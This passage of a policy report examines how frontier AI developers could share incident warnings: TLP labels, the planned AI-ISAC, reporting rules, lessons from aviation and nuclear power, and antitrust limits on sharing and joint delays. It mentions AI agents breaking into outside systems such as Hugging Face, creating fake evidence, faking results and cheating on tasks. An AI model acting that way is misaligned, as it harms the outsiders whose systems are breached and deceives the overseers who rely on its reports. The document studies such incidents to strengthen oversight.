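The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender first. The advisory about Chinese companies is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so a newspaper can print it. In the freight case, the developer might send rivals' security teams the search steps that led its agent to the password, label them TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and change the label to TLP:CLEAR after fixing the fault.

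The labels have no legal force of their own, so a company that ignores one mainly risks losing others' trust, though members of a group can write the protocol into a contract. The labels restrict who may read a warning, but not how the reader may use it. This matters more among AI developers than among banks, because a description of a model's weakness can also help a competitor build a better model. The Forum fills this gap with a list of permitted uses.

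### The planned AI-ISAC

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that a "pre-decisional memo" was still circulating and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. There is no public sign that the centre has opened since then.

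The information technology industry's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (IT-ISAC) thinks the government shouldn't create a separate ISAC for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of the tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, know their own sectors and have ways to receive secret information from the government, so officials can already send them warnings about AI.

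A new centre would compete with IT-ISAC for attention and perhaps for members. The argument for creating one is good for attacks in which criminals use AI, but much weaker for incidents in which no person is attacking. If an AI agent breaks into a company because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, there is no criminal to identify. Engineers at other AI developers most need the warning, and an ISAC for hospitals or water companies has little reason to include them.

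Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, also wants the government to build on existing channels, including the Forum's own. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he says that developers already have voluntary arrangements with the Commerce Department's centre and that strengthening trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. He asks Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share with each other and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. The request is reasonable, but his preference for existing channels would be easier to support if the Forum published enough for others to judge how well its own channel works.

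Another government channel, Gold Eagle, has since opened. It is run by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, and serves as a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find in other software, not for faults in the AI itself. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it checks reports, removes duplicates and speeds up repairs.

CISA published its AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook, with instructions for sharing information about attacks on AI systems, in January 2025 after exercises with companies and other governments. Victims use a checklist to report what happened, which model and systems the attack affected, what technical traces the attacker left and how they have responded. CISA then checks the information, asks other partners what they have seen and sends out warnings with Traffic Light Protocol labels.

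Taking part is voluntary. The playbook is a useful model because it sets out what companies should send and what the agency will do with it. But it defines an AI cybersecurity incident mainly as one that endangers an AI system or connected systems and information, which fits attacks on a model better than attacks carried out by one. The victim of an attack by an AI agent could still report an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but the agent's developer might find no obvious place on the form to describe what the agent did.

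CISA has lost many staff and seems to have little part in the White House's Super Intelligence Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts fear the force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

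The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. At least two analysts read it, and they may phone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the sender's name and removes identifying details from its files. If the hazard is urgent, it alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem. Many of the anonymous accounts go into a database that anyone can search.

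Even when a report is anonymous, the FAA might learn about the mistake in some other way, so it also promises not to fine the sender or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent and they filed the report within ten days, among other conditions. The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another recorded violation in the past five years, and the FAA can still record that a violation happened.

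NASA has received more than two million reports, with around 100,000 a year recently. The reports are useful for finding hazards but can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to submit one. A surge of reports about one airport may only mean that pilots there have started talking about the problem.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry also learned from a missed warning. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling before recovering in time. The lesson never properly reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the same sequence led to a partial meltdown in March 1979.

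In December 1979, the companies that ran the United States' nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to every plant. About every two years, it also sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

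INPO's plant ratings are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to talk openly to the visitors. But the heads of the companies, who care what their peers think, hear at a private meeting how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poorly rated plant costs its owner more to insure.

INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. For years, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the operating company's board a scathing letter, and several senior executives left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, thinks INPO's influence depends partly on the regulator's ability to step in.

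The regulator has had to protect INPO's confidentiality. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold some reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, despite a freedom-of-information request. Meserole asked Congress for clarity on a similar point.

American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO probably contributed, but so did new rules, better training and the closure of some weak plants, and nobody can separate these effects precisely.

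### What AI lacks

Neither system would transfer easily. Pilots report because the FAA can promise not to suspend their licences, and a suspension could end a career. AI engineers have no licence, and they fear being fired or sued by their employer. A reporting system for them would need to protect them from the developer at least as much as from the government.

It would also be harder to keep engineers at a few frontier developers anonymous than hundreds of thousands of American pilots. Whoever ran the reporting system would have to remove more detail from reports than NASA does, or keep the reports private.

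AI also has no equivalent of NASA, which has the technical skill to understand a report but no power to punish. The Commerce Department's testing centre comes closest in the United States, but it is a doubtful choice because it has a small budget and reports informally to a White House office. A university or a well-funded non-profit might do better if developers didn't control its funding.

Nuclear operators also had a big commercial advantage when they founded INPO, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. An operator in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania without losing customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same companies. Frontier developers also lack a shared insurer that could charge careless companies higher premiums, and no American regulator has clear authority to order a company to stop using a dangerous model, as the nuclear regulator could order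 the Peach Bottom plant to shut down. The European Commission has something closer to that power.

The visiting team is probably the most promising part to copy. A few engineers from several developers, led by someone independent, could review how another company monitors its agents, under the Forum's existing limits on the use of shared information. They could learn whether anyone reads the alarms without seeing how the company trains its models.

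### What developers must report

Voluntary channels let the sender decide whether an event matters. Three sets of rules take some of that choice away.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident as the state's law defines it | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
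| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU's AI Act requires only that developers of the most capable models report serious incidents "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must send updates every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep records for at least five years. Meta refused to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted these deadlines even though it is not a member of the Forum.

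The Hugging Face attack shows how much reporting duties depend on what triggers them. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the EU treated the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code would require a report by 25 July. California's law probably wouldn't require one, because the attack killed nobody and lawyers could dispute whether the agents' fake evidence met the law's test for deception. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within a day, so none of these deadlines would have made it act sooner.

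None of these rules clearly requires the authority that receives a report to warn other developers. If California's emergency office learned of a fault that several companies' models might share, it could publish an anonymized summary long afterwards, but that would be too late to help with an agent that is already running.

### The White House's notification protocol

The Super Intelligence Force is designing a national system that might cover more events. At its first meeting in October 2026, it agreed to create ways for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues", NDTV reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is in charge of building the system, according to Stan.

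This list is much broader than California's. Researchers find jailbreaks constantly, so requiring developers to report every one would quickly give officials more reports than they could read. The published description doesn't set a deadline or specify who would receive the reports, whether developers would have to take part, or whether the government would pass warnings to their rivals.

The force met again on 12 November, and Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA. The administration's tone towards companies had softened since October, when it warned them that it wouldn't tolerate delay. It now discussed ways to encourage people to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

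Accounts of the November meeting differ on who would benefit. CNA's report refers to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg and an unnamed official, says the force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. The difference matters because if an agent attacks a bank, the agent's developer may be at fault, and a promise not to penalise the developer could leave the bank with less help from regulators.

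As in aviation, the government could promise not to base a penalty on a prompt, honest report, while keeping the power to act on evidence from other sources. The promise would not cover deliberate wrongdoing. A blanket 12-month limit on liability would be cruder, and it might encourage companies to disclose old incidents while the offer lasts and say little afterwards.

CNA reported that companies that had signed the White House's safety accord agreed at a meeting on 3 December to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor whether models access computer systems "in unexpected ways". Companies can only report events they notice, so this monitoring may improve reporting more than another deadline would.

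### Do duties to report discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum, which warns that broad reporting duties discourage candour, suggests leaving near-misses and other minor events to voluntary channels.

The evidence from 2026 reflects poorly on those channels. CNA's November report notes that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident can't shorten the delay before discovery, which may include much of the 84 days in the Medicare case. But when outsiders find an incident before the developer has told anyone, the public has good reason to doubt that the developer would have disclosed it voluntarily.

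The Forum hasn't shown that a duty to report has reduced sharing. California's law took effect in January 2026, and in May the Forum still described its exchange as a success. This suggests that a narrow duty does little harm, but it doesn't refute the Forum's warning, because California's triggers are so narrow that few shared observations would meet them.

Aviation and nuclear power, the two industries the Forum cites as examples, have strict reporting duties alongside their voluntary systems. An airline must notify the accident board immediately after a crash, and nuclear operators must report some events to their regulator within an hour. Pilots still voluntarily report to NASA, and nuclear operators still open their plants to INPO, because each duty covers a well-defined event and the voluntary channels have their own protections.

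The Forum is therefore right about the need for separation but gives too little weight to compulsory reporting. A good rule for AI would require developers to send a short factual notice within about three days when an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, whether or not anyone got hurt. They could explain the cause later, as they do under the EU's code. The authority would have to send an anonymous technical warning to every frontier developer, including those outside the Forum, and couldn't use what a company said in a voluntary channel as proof that the company had reported late. Reporting near-misses could stay voluntary for now if the Forum starts to publish how many reports it receives.

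## What competition law allows developers to tell each other

For now, frontier developers have to talk to each other directly or through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and their lawyers have to decide what they can say. Few questions of competition law would arise if an authority passed every warning on to every developer, because the companies wouldn't be talking to each other. American competition law, usually called antitrust law, allows most safety warnings but is much stricter about agreements on when to release a model. People in the public debate in autumn 2026 often confused the two.

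### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement between separate parties. A developer doesn't violate it by holding back its own model, even if a rival holds one back the next day, as long as each decided independently. For example, Anthropic was reacting to public news when it halted its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's July announcement.

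Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means the agreement itself is the offence. The main examples are price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and restricting output. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that such an agreement hurt competition, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", and defendants win most of these cases. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then argue that the agreement helps competition, for example by leading to a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

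Which test applies matters a lot to a company's lawyers because the Justice Department can bring criminal charges over per se offences, with fines of up to $100 million for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals. Under either test, people who lost money because of an unlawful agreement can sue for three times their losses.

Exchanging information can be evidence of a hidden, illegal agreement, as when two companies compare their plans and then both raise prices. The exchange can also be unlawful in itself if it weakens competition. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. They hadn't agreed to stick to those prices, but the Supreme Court found the exchange unlawful because it tended to stabilise prices in a market dominated by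 a few sellers. Nine years later, in *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Court said that the legality of such exchanges depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

A federal appeals court applied these factors in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), when it let a lawsuit proceed over salary data that oil companies had exchanged. The court considered how recent and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. Sharing old, publicly available averages is much safer than privately sharing next year's plans.

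Frontier developers do badly on the first factor because there are so few of them. They do better on the second if they share only information about technical faults, because knowing that an agent cheats on impossible tasks doesn't help anyone set a price.

Safety is a weaker defence in competition law than engineers might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. A developer can therefore argue that a shared safety test makes the market work better, for instance by helping customers compare products, but it can't expect a court to accept that less competition would make the public safer, which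 is roughly the argument for developers agreeing to slow down together.

### Article 101 in the European Union

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty similarly bans agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement. If one company privately tells a rival about its future plans, and the rival listens without objecting and stays in the market, regulators can presume, even after a single meeting, that the rival took the plans into account. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

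EU competition law allows agreements that restrict competition if they improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The EU also has a standing exemption for joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading developers might well exceed that.

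In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Together with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, they had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and avoided competing to clean better than the law required. The Commission also told them which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard filler neck for the tank and discussions of the fluid's quality. By the same distinction, AI developers could agree on a common format for incident logs, but not to avoid building better monitors than one another.

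### Existing routes and their gaps

American law already offers developers four kinds of reassurance.

| Route | What it covers | What it protects against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity statement of 2014 | Technical information about cyber threats | In practice, action by the Justice Department and the FTC | Doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| Business-review letter | The plan a company describes | The Justice Department, which states its present intentions | Others can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
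| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, including exchanges of research information | Per se treatment, and triple damages if the companies notify the agencies | Excludes most limits on marketing or on members' other research |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Warnings of cyber threats and ways to defend against them | Antitrust claims and some other lawsuits | Covers threats to computer systems, not every AI fault, and is temporary |

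In an April 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to information such as malware signatures, which are technical and reveal little about prices or business plans. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the agencies can't stop others from suing, but courts may find such guidance persuasive. The statement probably doesn't settle questions about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases, according to the same analysis.

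A company can get more specific guidance by requesting a business-review letter. It describes a plan in writing before carrying it out, and the Justice Department replies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In October 2014 the department gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, which planned a platform called TruSTAR where companies, including competitors, could share details of cyberattacks anonymously. A group of AI developers could describe an exchange of jailbreaks or agent failures in much the same way. Companies often complain that answers take months, so developers would need one before an incident, although in 2020 the department promised answers within a week for some Covid-19 projects.

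The research act dates from 1984, and Congress later extended it to production and standard-setting. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to genuine joint research. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. The government then publishes the members' names and the general purpose of the project.

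This would suit developers that wanted to jointly study why agents fake their results. But the act doesn't cover exchanges of cost or sales information that the research doesn't require, and it generally doesn't let members restrict each other's outside research. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore concludes that the act would only partly protect agreements to slow AI development.

The 2015 Act goes furthest, letting private companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. It blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. As CNA explains, it also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules. It doesn't permit price fixing or exchanges of price and cost information.

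The Act's definitions were written for attacks on computers. A warning about how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face would probably be covered, since it describes a method of breaking into a system and the law doesn't seem to require a human attacker. A warning about a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen probably wouldn't be, because the prompt gets past the model's safeguards without endangering anyone's computer. Sharing that warning would still very likely be lawful under ordinary antitrust law.

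Developers also lost some general guidance in December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In the guidelines, the agencies had explained how they would judge joint projects. According to Felstead, they had also accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit. The case law didn't change, but cautious lawyers lost an official document to cite. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

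### Whether Congress has renewed the 2015 Act

As of 3 December 2026, Congress hadn't agreed a long-term renewal of the Act. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension, part of a temporary funding law, runs to 11 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

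The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a letter from 35 business associations that want Congress to keep this provision. A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has separately insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

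On 3 December, Senate leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the package's text was still under negotiation. The package could include a ten-year renewal, another short extension or neither.

If the Act lapses again, sharing technical warnings won't become illegal. The 2014 statement would remain in effect, and the Act would still protect what companies shared before the lapse. But companies would lose a firm statutory defence for new exchanges, and repeated short extensions make it hard to set up a permanent channel that relies on the Act.

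### Five messages

Suppose a safety engineer at one developer wants to send each of the following messages to a rival. No court has decided a case like these between AI developers, so the answers are judgements about American law.

| Message | Probable answer | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical warning: "If the practice form fails to load, our agent looks for the real one." | Lawful | The sender adds its business plans, or the group withholds warnings from a competitor to weaken it |
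| Root cause: "We rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any means." | Usually lawful | The companies agree which training methods they will all use or avoid |
| Dangerous-capability result: "Our unreleased model can break into a hospital's network without help." | Usually lawful if narrow | The message also reveals the model's general performance or commercial plans |
| Planned release date: "We launch on 3 March." | Risky | The company has already announced the date publicly |
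| Agreement to delay: "Neither of us will launch before June." | Probably unlawful | Each company decides alone, or a law requires or exempts the delay |

The technical warning is the easiest case because it helps the recipient avoid harm without revealing anything about the sender's business. The companies should still be careful about whom they exclude. If a warning channel became essential to selling a safe model, and its members kept out a smaller competitor to hold it back, that competitor could complain of a boycott. Confidentiality can be a good reason to limit membership, but the channel needs criteria that a newcomer can meet.

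The root cause of an incident may be a trade secret, but sharing it usually makes rivals stronger competitors. The legal problem arises when the recipients propose that they all stop training agents in the way that caused the incident. Even if the proposal is sensible, it would turn an exchange of information into an agreement about how to design products. Each company should decide for itself how to respond to the explanation.

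The third message is harder because the same fact matters for safety and for competition. Rivals could use it to check whether their own models have the ability and to strengthen their defences, but they might also learn that the sender is six months ahead of them. The sender can reduce this problem by reporting a single test result without the model's name, size or performance on commercial tasks. A neutral body could go further and say only that at least one model has passed a threshold. It also matters who at the rival company receives the message, because a product manager who sets launch dates has more use for news of a competitor's progress than a security engineer does.

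A release date has little safety value for a rival. Telling the rival would not automatically be illegal, but it would be legally risky because the information is secret, specific and about the future, and the market has few sellers. If both companies then moved their launches, the message would look like evidence of a deal. A developer that wants software makers to repair weaknesses before a powerful hacking model comes out can tell them what to fix and give the government the date. It can also announce the date publicly.

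The agreement to delay looks like a restriction of output. Holland & Knight warns that if a court sees it as a bare restriction, a safety justification is unlikely to save it. The companies would have a better case if the delay were a small and necessary part of a real joint project. Suppose two developers jointly build a fix for a fault in both their agents, and each holds back the affected feature for ten days while they test the fix. A court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason to that delay than to a promise to launch nothing before June. But the companies would still have to explain why each couldn't have waited on its own.

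In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting this. The case gave enforcers a lasting reason to be suspicious of such cooperation. Competitors can agree to delay safety equipment as well as dangerous products, and the two kinds of meeting may look much the same to an outsider.

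### The argument of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, started the public argument on 12 September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He suggested that developers in democratic countries could agree on checkpoints, where a model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass certain safety tests before further development or release. They might also limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging", and a footnote raised the possibility of "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". His request is for specific waivers, whereas Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated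 slowdown.

Government mediation alone probably wouldn't protect developers from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that officials couldn't give them immunity that Congress hadn't authorised. Developers that slowed down together because the White House encouraged them would face the same objection. But they can jointly ask Congress to make a slowdown compulsory, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

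Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the three developers holding safety talks didn't need a waiver for them, NDTV Profit reported. He compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety. Lehane and Amodei don't necessarily disagree about the law, because Lehane was discussing cooperation on safety and Amodei was discussing limits on development. The talks would extend to such limits if the companies began to discuss how long to hold back their next models.

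Ferguson said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He argued that the companies were asking for barriers to entry, and that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His concern is reasonable, because companies that lead the market would gain from safety rules that newcomers can't afford, especially if the leaders wrote the rules together. But his argument is stronger against letting them set standards or agree on limits than against letting them exchange warnings, which could help newcomers if they were included in the exchange.

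Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could allow safety cooperation and pointed to the 2014 statement as a model. He said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

Two Biden administration officials agreed that existing law was enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said it already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI had no exemption from it. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Both were leading their agencies when the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines in 2024, which makes it less surprising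 that companies want something in writing, even if Khan and Kanter are right about the law.

Outside the agencies, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects milder views from antitrust specialists. Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance or business-review letters would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber selected the specialists, so the collection isn't a representative survey, but it suggests that people who usually disagree about antitrust hold fairly similar views on this question.

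Kanter and Lehane seem right about warnings, root causes and carefully limited test results, and new guidance from the agencies would probably settle most remaining doubts. Amodei seems right that a binding joint slowdown needs more than new guidance. Whether Congress should permit one depends on how dangerous uncontrolled progress would be and how far anyone trusts the companies to use the permission honestly. Antitrust lawyers have no special ability to judge the danger.

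### The Banks-Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would create two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about a "covered" AI security risk, in good faith and solely for a security purpose. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI solely to reduce such a risk, provided they first told the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict.

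The covered risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, theft or copying by certain foreign countries, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or control it. The Hugging Face attack would easily qualify. The stray visa applications might not, because Anthropic could still stop the model after noticing them.

A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for security, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. This test would be hard for a joint delay to meet, because any company that is behind its rivals also benefits commercially when everyone waits.

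The information exemption expressly excludes price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. The exemption for delays has no such express exclusion, although the exclusive-purpose test would probably rule out most of this conduct there too. The bill would require notice before a delay begins, but it wouldn't require approval or a waiting period, or limit how long the delay could last. It would also make the notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never know about a delay that affected them.

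The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The bill doesn't let the government block an otherwise valid delay merely because it harms customers. An earlier House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would also require notice to the FTC, and companies would lose the exemption if either agency determined that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That would protect the public better but give companies less certainty, because an agency could remove the exemption after they had relied on it.

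Google supports the Senate bill, and so does the health sector's ISAC, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

The proposal, S. 5105, isn't law. The bill was sent to the Judiciary Committee. In September, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that lawmakers had included it in the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) similarly reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. But as of 3 December the final defence bill was still under negotiation, so it wasn't clear whether the exemption would survive.

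The part on information is worth passing, mainly because it covers AI faults that the 2015 Act misses. The part on delays needs more safeguards, because an emergency pause could otherwise easily become an arrangement that suits the leading companies. An official should have to approve each delay within a few days, the approval should expire after about a month unless renewed, and the government should at least publish that there is a delay and how long it will last.

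### Legal risk and the fear of it

A developer that sends a purely technical warning runs very little antitrust risk. Antitrust agencies have encouraged this kind of sharing for over a decade, and a private plaintiff would have to show that the warning reduced competition and caused a loss. An agreement to delay carries a serious risk because customers could claim that it made them pay more or wait longer. The risk from the other messages falls between these two.

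Legal uncertainty can still deter companies from sharing what the law allows. A lawyer who approves a warning would get far more blame if it leads to a lawsuit than credit if it helps a rival. Even a case the company wins could take years and expose its internal emails. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination in 2024. Similar doubts held back the exchange of information about Chinese companies copying American models.

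The earlier game shows how much this fear can matter, whether or not it is justified. In that game, the sender lost 1 by sharing a jailbreak, and the threshold was about 0.31 with a 25% chance of detection. Suppose that lawyers on both sides treat the legal risk as a further loss of 2. The total loss is then 3, and the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 0.25 × 7), or about 0.63. For a training flaw, where the sender already loses 8, the same fear raises the loss to 10. That equals the benefit of receiving one, so developers gain nothing by exchanging them. Guidance that removed the fear would bring the jailbreak threshold back to 0.31, but the threshold for the training flaw would still be about 0.94. This suggests that legal clarity would help most with information that developers already lose little by sharing, and would do little about commercial reasons for silence.

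Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse, just as some of the self-driving companies seem to have used privacy. A developer that says the law prevents it from sharing a particular kind of warning can take up Woodward's offer, describe the warning and request a business-review letter. If it never asks, or gets a favourable letter and still shares nothing, the law probably wasn't the main obstacle.

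### Safeguards for meetings and messages

Most of the practical precautions are cheap:

- The companies write down the safety purpose of the exchange and the kinds of information it covers.
- Each meeting has an agenda that an antitrust lawyer has approved, and a lawyer attends whenever the discussion may touch on unreleased models.
- Safety and security engineers take part, while people who set prices or launch dates stay out.
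- Nobody discusses prices, costs, customers, computing budgets or release plans. If someone raises them, the chair stops the discussion and the minutes record it.
- A neutral intermediary removes commercial details and combines results where it can.
- Recipients limit who can see the information and use it only for safety.
- Each company decides on its own what to do about a warning and keeps a record of its reasons.
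- The group publishes fair criteria for joining.

Using an intermediary isn't a complete defence. If it collects each developer's release plans and tells every other developer what to expect, courts can treat the whole arrangement as a conspiracy with the intermediary at its centre. It should refuse commercial information it doesn't need. The small number of companies also limits what combining results can achieve. The agencies' health care guidelines, withdrawn in 2023, treated some surveys as safe if, among other conditions, at least five providers contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than a quarter of it. Six frontier developers could barely meet the first condition and might well fail the second.

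Competition law also affects who should write an advisory group's conclusions. In 1971, McDonnell & Miller was losing business to Hydrolevel, which made a new safety device for boilers. A McDonnell & Miller executive served on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which maintained the boiler safety code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman sent a reply suggesting that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An advisory group that let one developer's engineer draft its warning about another developer's product could also be held liable, even if its other members acted honestly. This is another reason to let rivals supply test results but not help write the conclusions.

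Legal review shouldn't delay an urgent warning. A developer whose agent is breaking into other companies' systems can't wait for two legal departments to agree on an agenda. Lawyers could approve a short form in advance, with spaces for what the agent did, what triggered the behavior, how to test for it and how to stop it. The duty engineer could then fill in the form and send it without further approval, as long as she added nothing about the company's plans.
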